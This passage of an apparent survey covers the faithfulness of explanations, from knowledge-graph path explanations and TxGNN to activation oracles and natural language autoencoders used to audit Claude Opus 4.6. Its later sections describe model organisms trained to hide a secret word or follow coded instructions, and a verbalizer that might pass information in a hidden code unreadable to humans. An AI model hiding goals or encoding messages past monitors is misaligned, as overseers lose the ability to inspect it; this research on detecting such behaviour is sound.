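### Right path, remembered answer

Other systems rely more on the language model's memory. *KnowPath* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first has the model write down relevant triples from memory and join them into a path. This path guides a search of up to three rounds through Freebase. If the search doesn't find an answer, the system answers from the remembered path.

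With the model DeepSeek-V3, KnowPath correctly answered 73.5% of the questions in ComplexWebQuestions, which are difficult and take several steps. With the search switched off, leaving only the remembered path, it still got 64.7% right. Even if the two sets of correct answers overlapped as little as possible, more than half of the questions it got right with the search were ones it also got right without it. On an easier set, the two scores were 89.0% and 83.1%, so that share was at least about 80%. For questions the model can answer without the search, a path from Freebase may be a good way to check the answer, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

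The way a system learns to choose paths can also lead it to choose paths that don't explain the answer. *Reliable Reasoning Path* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to propose paths, using as examples the shortest paths between something in the question and the known answer. But a short path may reach the right answer through a relation the question didn't ask about. If the question is where someone was born, "citizen of, France" is as short as "born in, France" and ends in the same place. A second module ranks the paths and removes redundant ones before the model answers. This may well improve the answers, but it can't show whether the model used the paths it received.

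### The knowledge grounded rate

Liu and colleagues try to measure how much of a system's output comes from the graph. They sort each answer into one of three categories and give it a weight $w_i$:

- The answer comes entirely from a search of the graph (weight 1).
- The graph supplies candidates, and the language model chooses among them using its own knowledge (weight 0.5).
- The language model answers from memory (weight 0).

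The knowledge grounded rate is the average weight over all $N$ questions:

$$\text{KGR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

If six of ten answers come from the graph, two are mixed and two come from memory, the rate is (6 + 1 + 0)/10, or 70%. The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini on WebQSP, where most questions need one or two steps, and on ComplexWebQuestions, where most also contain a condition such as the fight song. F1 measures how well the answers match the correct ones, counting missing and extra answers as errors. Both measures run from 0 to 100.

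| Method | WebQSP, F1 | WebQSP, grounded rate | Complex, F1 | Complex, grounded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no graph | 46.4 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 57.8 | 69.1 |

The model does fairly well without a graph, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a system used its graph. CCoR has the highest grounded rate, mainly because it checks conditions in the graph. When the model checked them from its own knowledge instead, the rate on the complex questions fell from 69.1 to 49.8. A newer model also raised CCoR's rate on 500 questions with at least one condition, from 61.9 with GPT-4.1-mini to 77.3 with GPT-5.4-mini.

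For answers in the top category, there is good reason to call the path faithful, because the database query that follows it returns the answer. But the language model chose the relations, and it may have reached an answer first and then picked relations that led to it. Neither the path nor the rate would reveal this. Liu and colleagues based the rate on a record of which part of the system produced each answer, and didn't test it by changing the graph.

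They also multiply the rate by F1 to get a combined score, Faithful-F1, which can hide whether the answers that come from the graph are right. Suppose half of a system's answers come from the graph and half from memory, and half of all its answers are right. The combined score is 0.25 whether the right answers are the ones from the graph or the ones from memory.

### Changing the graph to see if the answer follows

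The more direct test is to edit the graph, as in the earlier example of making Houston the capital of Texas. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested older systems that combined BERT with a graph of common-sense facts, and changed every link in the graph after training. With the real graph, one system scored 68.0% on a set of science questions, compared with 62.0% for a model without a graph. It still scored 67.7% when a program replaced the relations with implausible ones, and 67.6% when all but ten links were deleted. The system had evidently gained something from the graph, but it hardly needed the facts in it to answer these questions.

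On a second set of questions, the facts mattered more. Randomly swapping relations between links lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 53.4%, the same accuracy as with no graph. The program's changes lowered it only to 55.5%, but the program had learned to pick changes that preserved accuracy, so its results show which changes the system can tolerate rather than the effect of a typical error.

These systems also produced path explanations, which showed the links they weighted most. For a question about someone who chose not to print his cards, one path was "print, antonym, handwritten". In the altered graph it became "print, not desires, handwritten". Three people rated paths from questions the system had answered correctly. The average relevance rating was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with the real graph. The raters often disagreed, and they also saw paths for the wrong answer options,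 which may have lowered the ratings.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions. Each prompt contained facts from Wikidata, usually 50 triples. Canedo then replaced these with the triples for a different question. When the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge as well, F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.627 to 0.231. Almost all of the remaining score came from questions the models could already answer without a graph, where F1 was 0.551, compared with 0.006 on the others. The models often answered those familiar questions correctly even though the prompt contained facts about something else, so no path through those facts could have been the reason for the answer.

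When the prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, they scored 0.005 with the wrong triples. Canedo attributes the low score to models declining to answer. The instruction seems to stop models from answering from memory, at least when the facts are obviously irrelevant. This is encouraging for path explanations, but Canedo didn't choose the replacement triples to contradict the right answer, and a model might treat one false fact among many true ones quite differently.

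In another experiment, Canedo kept the triples needed for the answer and replaced all the others with irrelevant ones. F1 barely changed, at 0.579 before and 0.583 after, so the models could still find the relevant facts. However, the share of cited triples that matched the supplied facts fell slightly, from 91.4% to 88.8%, which a developer who tracked only the answers would miss.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to the Houston test because it changes a single link in a two-step question. The models had learned the graph during training and were then prompted to assume that one fact was different. To answer correctly, a model had to use the new fact for one step and its memory for the other, but the models often relied on memory for both. This is a reason for caution about path explanations, although a system that looks up its facts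 in an outside graph might do better.

Tests like these can also produce the explanation. *XGRAG* (2026) removes or alters parts of the graph one at a time, has the language model answer again, and measures how much the answer's meaning changes. The parts that cause the largest changes become the explanation. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) does much the same with single points, links or short stretches of a path. These tests show which parts affect the answer, which searching the graph for a path does not. But the model can fill in a removed fact from memory. If it learned in training that Austin is the capital of Texas, deleting that triple may not change the answer, even if the model had been relying on it. Replacing Austin with Houston is a better test because the graph then contradicts the model's memory. Removal can also miss a fact that appears in two places, since the model can use the other copy.

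### The links that a drug prediction needs

*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes TxGNN, a system that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease, including the many diseases that have no approved drug. It works on a medical knowledge graph with about 124,000 points, such as drugs, diseases and genes, and 8 million links. TxGNN is a better starting point for explanation because it has no language model that could answer from its training text.

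TxGNN is a graph neural network, which stores a list of numbers for every point in the graph and updates it using the point's neighbours. At each layer, the list $h_i$ for point $i$ becomes

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_r \frac{1}{|N_r(i)|} \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} W_r^{(l)} h_j^{(l-1)}$$

Here $N_r(i)$ is the set of neighbours joined to $i$ by relation $r$, and the matrix $W_r$ converts a neighbour's list into a message. A disease might therefore receive one average message from its associated genes and another from its symptoms. After several layers, the network compares the drug's list with the disease's list and outputs a probability that the drug would help.

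To explain its predictions, the researchers add a gate to every link. Writing $m$ for the message that travels along a link and $z$ for the state of its gate, the receiving point gets

$$\hat{m} = z\,m + (1 - z)\,b$$

An open gate ($z = 1$) lets the message through, while a closed gate ($z = 0$) replaces it with $b$, a stand-in message learned for that type of relation. A small network sets the gates and is trained to close as many as possible while keeping TxGNN's predictions close to the originals. Each link also gets an importance score between 0 and 1, and the user sees paths of important links from the disease to the drug.

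Using gates to close links inside the network ties the explanation more closely to the computation than searching for a path would. Closing a link changes the prediction if the prediction depends on it, whereas a search can find a medically sensible path that the network barely uses. Keeping only the links with importance above 0.5, about 15% of the total, lowered TxGNN's area under the precision-recall curve, an accuracy score where 1 is perfect, from 0.890 to 0.886. Keeping only the other 85% lowered it to 0.628.

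These figures are good evidence that the selected links carry most of the information TxGNN needs, but weaker evidence for any one diagram. Fifteen per cent of the graph is still over a million links, while a user sees only a few paths for a single drug and disease. Because the training favours closing gates, it may keep only one of two links that carry the same information. TxGNN also fills out the list of a poorly documented disease by blending in those of similar diseases. The gates act on the graph's links, so a path doesn't necessarily show how much this blending affected the prediction.

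TxGNN ranked amyl nitrite among the five best candidates for treating a rare disorder in which a mutation in the gene AVPR2 makes the body retain too much water. The path ran from the disorder to AVPR2, then to congestive heart failure, the gene NPR1 and the drug. Huang, Chandak and colleagues found medical literature that fits this path, since heart failure also involves fluid retention and NPR1 helps the body excrete water. That makes the path worth a doctor's attention, but it doesn't show that TxGNN relied on those links to make its prediction.

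### Necessary and sufficient explanations

Predicting that a drug treats a disease is a case of knowledge graph completion, or predicting triples missing from a graph. In *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) set out common definitions for explaining these predictions. An explanation is a set of triples from the training data. It is necessary if retraining the model without those triples lowers the prediction's rank, and sufficient if training on them alone produces nearly the same prediction.

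TxGNN's two accuracy tests follow the same logic, but they switch off links in a network that has already learned from the full graph. Retraining instead tests which facts the model needed to learn from, but it takes a lot of computation, so most methods only estimate the result. Retraining hardly works for sufficient explanations, because a model can't learn much from two or three triples. One workaround adds the explanation's facts to other entities in the graph and checks whether the model then makes the same prediction for them, but it can return only part of an explanation. If a graph connects Paris to Europe through Île-de-France and France, the full explanation for "Paris is in Europe" is that three-step path, but the workaround returns only the first step.

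Lonardi and colleagues want researchers to report an explanation's length alongside its effect. If removing one triple moves a prediction from 1st place to 16th, and removing two moves it to 31st, neither explanation is better overall, because the first is shorter and the second has more effect. They also show that a common score can mislead. The score is the average of 1 divided by each prediction's rank, so a lower score means that removing the explanations had more effect. If two predictions both start in 2nd place, moving both to 3rd gives a score of 0.33, while moving only one of them to 4th gives 0.38. The first change looks more effective, even though the total drop is two places in both cases.

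They compared several methods on 50 predictions that a model had ranked first. The most effective method removed about four triples per prediction, and 72% of the predictions still ranked first after retraining. The least effective removed one triple per prediction, and 96% still ranked first. So for most predictions, the top ranking didn't depend on the "necessary" explanation, perhaps because other triples in the graph supported the same conclusion.

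None of these scores depends on what the triples mean. Lonardi and colleagues argue that an explanation should answer a user's question, such as whether a reaction would rank lower if the model had never seen a certain other reaction. They therefore call for evaluation with people, and warn that a triple's effect on a prediction is not evidence of cause and effect in the real world.

### The pilot with clinicians and scientists

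Huang, Chandak and colleagues had run a small evaluation of this kind with five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. Each participant judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct, and rated their own confidence. They saw paths for some predictions and only the drug and TxGNN's confidence score for the others. With the paths, their accuracy was 46% higher (p = 0.044) and their confidence 49% higher (p = 0.004), but they took longer to decide. Eleven of the twelve agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable.

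The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because three quarters of the predictions were correct, so a participant who accepted all of them would have scored 75%. Anything that made people more willing to agree with TxGNN would probably have raised their accuracy, including a convincing path unrelated to the prediction. The study didn't test such paths. It was also small and recruited partly through personal contacts, and the accuracy gain only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

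Some participants used the paths to examine which molecules a drug acts on and what side effects it might have. For that purpose, the links have to be medically correct, but it doesn't matter whether TxGNN relied on them.

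## Models trained to answer questions about activations

Unlike a doctor weighing up a drug prediction, someone checking a model for hidden behaviour needs to know what is inside the model. Bronzini and colleagues tried to find this out for Llama by putting its activations into a second prompt and letting Llama write about them. Researchers have since built on this idea to make tools that answer plain-English questions about an activation. A language model that writes text about an activation is called a verbalizer, and the model that the activation comes from is called the target model.

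### An activation in place of a word

An activation is as long as the list of numbers that a model looks up for a word of its prompt, so software can swap one for the other. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used prompts such as a placeholder followed by "Please repeat the previous message". While the model processes this prompt, the software overwrites the placeholder's activation at an early layer $k$:

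$$\bar{h}^{\,k}_{\text{placeholder}} = h^{\ell}_{i}$$

Here $h^{\ell}_{i}$ is the activation being studied, taken from layer $\ell$ at word position $i$ of the original text. The model then continues as usual and writes out what the "message" was.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, independently developed the same method and used different prompts for different purposes. "The capital of X is" tests whether the model can produce a country's capital from the country's activation, and "Tell me facts about X" tests whether a name's activation represents what the name refers to. In one example, they took the activation at the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers. The output was first about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great.

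Neither method needs any training, but a reader can't easily tell which parts of the output come from the activation. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only "Mount Everest", and the model may have added the rest because it makes a likely sentence. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word by how much the activation raised its probability:

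$$\text{relevance} = P(\text{word} \mid \text{activation inserted}) - P(\text{word} \mid \text{not inserted})$$

Both probabilities are conditional on the earlier words of the output. In an invented example, "Everest" might have a probability of 0.60 with the activation and 0.05 without it, for a relevance of 0.55. After "Mount Everest is a popular", the word "tourist" might have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48, for a relevance of 0.02.

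The score can miss information that the model adds. If someone inserts the activation for France into "The capital of X is", the answer "Paris" will have a high relevance even if the model looked up the capital during the second run, as Llama may have done with its facts about Charlemagne. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the later layers can get the information from the activation, not that the activation contains it.

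### Training on questions and answers

An ordinary model is not trained with activations from its middle layers in its prompt, so it may handle them badly. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a verbalizer to answer questions about such activations. They put an instruction, such as to be formal, before an ordinary message and recorded the target model's activations. GPT then wrote questions and answers about the instruction, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and "Formal and professional". The verbalizer is a copy of the target model, trained to give GPT's answer when it receives the activations and the question. Barez and colleagues see this as a fix for the unfamiliar input in Patchscopes, but they question how well the training carries over to other kinds of activation.

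Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used much broader training, with about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about the target model's instructions, from LatentQA
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement in it is true
- Requests to predict the words just before or after the ones the activations came from

For a yes-or-no example, the target model reads a film review, and the software records three activations from layer 18. The verbalizer, which they call an activation oracle, gets a prompt containing the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and "Is this a positive sentiment?" If the review is positive, training makes "Yes" more likely. The software adds each activation to the oracle's own instead of overwriting it:

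$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's activation at a question mark and $v$ is the target model's activation. The fraction keeps the direction of $v$, and multiplying by $\|h\|$ gives it the same length as $h$. This lets the oracle take activations from any layer without a large one overwhelming its own.

In the main tests, the target models were twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B. Other researchers had trained each copy to give hints about a different secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever writing it. The oracle received activations from a conversation that didn't contain the word, and a question asking for it. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. An oracle that ignored the activations would give the same answer to a given question for all twenty models, so it could be right at most 5% of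 the time.

Other gains were smaller. When a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. The oracle also identified behavior that training had introduced, such as giving risky financial advice, but only as well as an existing method. On all four tests, the oracles matched or beat every method that examines the model's internals, and on three they also matched or beat the best method that only uses prompts.

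Each target model had one artificial trait, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that normal training changes far more. They also built each oracle from a copy of the target model that did not yet have the trait. An auditor may not have such a copy. In a study posted on the forum LessWrong, oracles built from a model that already had the unwanted trait rarely identified it.

### A model that only reads the text

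An oracle may answer correctly without revealing anything about the target model beyond what was in its input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this by giving one model the target's activations and a question, and another the target's input text and the same question. Anyone who has the activations normally has the text too, so an oracle is useful only if it does better than the model given the text.

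The questions came from a benchmark that both Patchscopes and LatentQA used. For example, the verbalizer might have to name the dollar from a text that mentions the United States. Other questions asked which sport an athlete plays or which company makes a product. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, and each time the target, the verbalizer and the text-only model started as the same model. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

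| Model | LatentQA's method | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The text-only model had no training for the task, yet it matched or beat both verbalizers on average. LatentQA's method did better on some questions, such as athletes' sports on Llama (0.84 against 0.76), and worse on others, such as which country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58). The scoring also favoured Patchscopes, because the researchers inserted each activation at every layer in turn and counted a question as correct if any output contained the answer. Patchscopes' scores were also unstable. Rerunning it with the inputs in a different order gave 0.49 instead of 0.38.

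A verbalizer could do well on this benchmark by recovering the input from the activations and answering from the text. To check whether the activations contain enough information for that, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama to reproduce a text from its layer 15 activations, using passages from a collection of 8.8 million, and tried it on the benchmark's inputs. It reproduced them almost exactly when given the activations of every word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. The best score with a single activation was 13, and the output often had the right structure but the wrong details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

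They then gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama, which had no access to the activations. Using text recovered from all the activations, Llama scored 0.82 on currencies, compared with 0.79 for LatentQA's method. The two scored about the same on most of the other questions. This shows that LatentQA's verbalizer could get its scores by recovering the text, but doesn't prove that it does.

### Giving the verbalizer and the target different knowledge

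A verbalizer can also answer from what it learned in its own training. To separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target's, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on biographies and interviews about them. They then gave the verbalizer the target's activations for a prompt about one of these people.

In one version, the attributes fitted the names, and LatentQA's verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target, its accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. For example, if the target had learned that Maria Silva comes from Norway, the verbalizer would be more likely to answer "Brazil", which is a reasonable guess from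 the name but gives no information about the target.

In another version, the researchers made up the attributes as well, so nobody could guess them from the names. They also varied which model had learned the facts. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

| Which model learned the facts | LatentQA's method | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 24% | 35% |
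| Verbalizer only | 27% | 37% |

The verbalizers did no better when both they and the target had learned the facts than when only the verbalizers had. In the last row, the target had learned nothing about these people, so the correct answers cannot have come from its knowledge. Some were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute in these two rows had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes again had many attempts at each question.

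The zeros in the first row are weaker evidence against verbalizers than they seem, because a verbalizer could score there only by writing made-up words it had never encountered. The facts may also have been hard for any method to read, since a probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 25% when both models had learned the facts.

These experiments undermine two common inferences. A verbalizer's correct statement of a fact about the world isn't evidence that the target had the fact, because the verbalizer may have supplied it. A high score on questions that can be answered from the input text isn't evidence that the verbalizer reports what the target did with the text.

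These results leave open whether activations contain more than the input. The text-only model was a copy of the target, so it presumably computed similar activations when it read the text and could use whatever they contained. It can also be useful to learn that a particular activation still holds the wording of the input, because a model may discard some of that wording during processing. The secret-word result also remains valid, since the word was in neither the text nor the oracle's training for these models.

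### Questions that the text can't answer

Karvonen and colleagues had already responded to an earlier version of this criticism by creating fictional people with ordinary attributes, such as pizza or the board game mancala. Their oracles had not been trained on these people and received only the activations for "My name is" followed by the name. Untrained open models identified about 5% of the attributes correctly, fully trained oracles about 14%, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku 35%. The trained oracles seem to recover some of what the target models learned, but they miss most of it.

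In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought written by the target model into two parts. Sonnet then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. For instance, if the target is partway through a maths problem, the question could be which method it will try next. The oracle gets only the activations from the first part.

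They also built a set of tests, one of which gives the oracle activations from identical words in different contexts. The phrase "so the total is" might follow a sum about apples in one case and a sum about train times in another. An oracle that only recovers the words will answer the same way both times. With all their changes, the average score over the tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The largest single gain came from the new questions. A combined score for avoiding false claims rose from 69% to 85%.

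On one task, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last fifty. The higher score was better than the same model's score with the full text. This is the kind of result needed to answer Li and colleagues' criticism, though 2.10 is still a poor score.

Bauer and colleagues also trained a model to answer the same questions from the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains, but they wouldn't help anyone monitor a model whose text they can already read.

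### Why leading questions produce false answers

A question about a patient's name implies there is a name to find. If the activation doesn't contain the name, the oracle still has to write something, and a common name is a more likely continuation than a statement that the name is missing. The result is a confabulation, a specific, confident, false claim.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they say the oracles often answer "even when confidence is low". Bauer and colleagues suspect that activations often don't contain the answers to LatentQA's questions. If so, training on those questions rewards guessing.

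Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, measured how often verbalizers make up details. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one-sentence summaries of patient notes, took the activation at the last word, and asked three trained verbalizers about the patient. An activation oracle made up a name in 99% of cases, LatentQA's verbalizer in 90%, and a third verbalizer, UAV, in 87%. All three were at least 99% accurate on the patient's sex, so a user who checked that answer first might well trust the name too.

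Vaguer questions don't solve the problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles' answers are often too vague to check, and that pressing for specifics leads to confident false claims. Careful wording can at least remove some biases. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

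The wording of a question can also make an oracle miss information that is in the activations. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested an oracle on activations from text in which the target had already written its answer. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. Failing to find a secret is therefore weak evidence that a model has none, unless the same question has worked on a model known to have one.

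A useful check is to ask the same question about activations from an unrelated text. If the oracle names the same patient or secret, the answer came from the question or from what the oracle learned in training. Bauer and colleagues rewarded oracles for passing a similar test and for other qualities. This improved some scores and lowered others.

### Estimating how far to trust an answer

Users could discard many false answers if they knew how likely each answer was to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways of estimating this likelihood for four oracles on the secret-word task. Confidence estimates are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, answers with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

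The oracles' stated confidence was not a reliable sign that their answers were right. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B gave its confidence as "100" almost every time, though only 22% of its answers were right. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B reported higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong.

Asking the same question twenty times, with some randomness, and using the share of the most common answer as the confidence worked much better. If "moon" comes up in 15 of 20 answers, the confidence is 75%. For Qwen3-8B, this estimate was off by about 6 percentage points on average, and for the other three oracles by 13 to 18 points at the standard level of randomness. Bauer and colleagues used agreement as a filter. Their oracle named the secret word correctly 47% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94% were right, but only 19% of the cases remained.

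If the user can list the possible answers, the software can instead measure the probability the oracle assigns to each one and choose the most probable. Torrielli and colleagues call this forced choice.

| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% |

Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the twenty possible words. Many were words like "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. In about a third to a half of these cases, the oracle picked the right word under forced choice, so it had picked up more from the activations than it wrote. The more confident half of its forced-choice answers were right at least 90% of the time.

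But forced choice always returns one of the listed words, even for a model that has no secret, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list to offer. Agreement can be misleading outside the secret-word task. In that task, only the activations can reveal the word, so an oracle that keeps giving the same answer is probably reading it from them. But the verbalizer that guesses "Brazil" from a name might do so twenty times out of twenty, whatever the target had learned.

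### Writing out the text first

Zhao and colleagues use two models. The first, the inverter, turns the activation into text without access to any question. The second answers questions from that text alone. If an answer is wrong, the user can check the text to see whether the information was missing or the second model misread it.

The inverter first learns to reproduce the original text. The researchers then have it write several versions of each text, score them on how well they preserve the main point, specific details, and names and numbers, and train it to prefer the better ones. On questions about short texts, with one activation from Llama 3.1 8B for each text, this method scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA's method, 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.03 for Patchscopes. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the model that judged the answers had also supplied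 scores for training the inverter.

On the patient summaries, the method made up a name in only 10% of cases, but it gave the right name in only 3%, compared with 1 to 9% for the other verbalizers. So the improvement comes from leaving the name out. The preference training also lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same score as a model given no information about the patient, and made more than a quarter of the inverter's outputs on the short texts highly repetitive.

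The method still has the limit that Li and colleagues identified, but makes it visible by presenting its output as a reconstruction of the input. Training an inverter to reproduce the input doesn't reward it for mentioning anything else, so it would probably miss a secret word that the target model never wrote. Natural language autoencoders score a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it, rather than by comparing it with the original text.

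## Natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it for unwanted behaviour and publishes the results in a report called a system card. For Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, the researchers used a verbalizer that receives one activation, without a question, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Anthropic called this tool an activation oracle in the system card and promised to explain its training later. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gave that explanation in May. The verbalizer is one half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The other half, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text alone.

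Natural language autoencoders appeal to auditors mainly because they work without a question, and auditors often don't know what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the reason. A leading question also can't have caused an unprompted mention of Russian.

### From an activation to text and back

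An NLA involves three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model stays unchanged. It reads a text, and the software records its activation at one layer and one word position.
2. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one word. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor is cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the passages and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation.

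Training tries to make the rebuilt list match the original. With $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the verbalizer's text and $\text{AR}(z)$ for the reconstructor's output, the loss is the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\right]$$

The software first scales every activation to the same length, so only its direction matters.

The reconstructor and the verbalizer need different kinds of training. The reconstructor outputs numbers, so one can use calculus to find how a small change to each of its weights would change the error. Training it is ordinary regression, with texts as inputs and activations as the right answers. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its weights affect the error only through the words it writes, and a word can't change by a small amount, since there is nothing halfway between "rabbit" and "mouse".

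The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several texts about the same activation, and training makes the texts that lead to lower reconstruction error more likely. Suppose four texts lead to errors of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The last two errors are below the average of 0.4, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write texts like those two. The actual reward is the negative logarithm of the error, which ranks the texts in the same order. The verbalizer and the reconstructor train at the same time, on the same batches of activations.

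### Keeping the text readable

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or even related to the activation's meaning. Nonsense would get a perfect score if the reconstructor could decode it. In early experiments, some NLAs started to produce garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this mainly by giving both halves a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" there. One passage on Korean history breaks off in the middle of a name, at "Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude notes that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing, and that the passage is a formal chronicle about to describe a cabinet meeting. They then train the verbalizer to write such summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor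 to produce the activations from the summaries.

The verbalizer is thus first trained on Claude's guesses about what a model might be representing, which Claude makes without seeing any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They hope to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of chats, since a chat would also invite Claude to guess what an AI assistant is thinking.

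During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of the summaries. It compares the probability $p(w)$ that the verbalizer gives to each possible next word with the probability $p_0(w)$ that it gave just after the warm start:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{p_0(w)}$$

In a choice between only two words, raising the probability of a nonsense word from 0.001 to 0.9 gives a penalty of 5.9, while raising the probability of an ordinary word from 0.3 to 0.4 gives a penalty of only 0.02. The verbalizer can still drift into a code, but only if the code improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

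### Fraction of variance explained

To measure reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the NLA with a system that ignores its input and always outputs the average activation, $\bar{h}$. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Suppose there are just two activations, (1, 3) and (3, 1). Their average is (2, 2), and always guessing this average gives a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 for each activation. If the NLA rebuilds them as (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5), its squared error for each is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the FVE is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

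The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount, so progress slows over time. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study on the Alignment Forum, reports an FVE of 0.61 for the Opus 4.6 NLA, which is at the low end of the range.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that FVE compares lists of numbers, not claims. An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the text is true. FVE is also a poor guide to which of two NLAs is more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests of whether the text reveals something they could expect the activation to contain. The Opus 4.6 NLA did best on four, despite having a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models.

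Scores on these tests rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the Opus NLA's score went from 83% to 86%. The tests only track an NLA's progress, since a model given the original text would probably do well on all five.

### Testing for a hidden code

Readable text could still contain a hidden code. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they might come to use the order of the passages, or a choice between two synonyms, to pass on information that no human reader would notice. The text would then look like an explanation, but the reconstructor would be relying on the code instead of the text's meaning.

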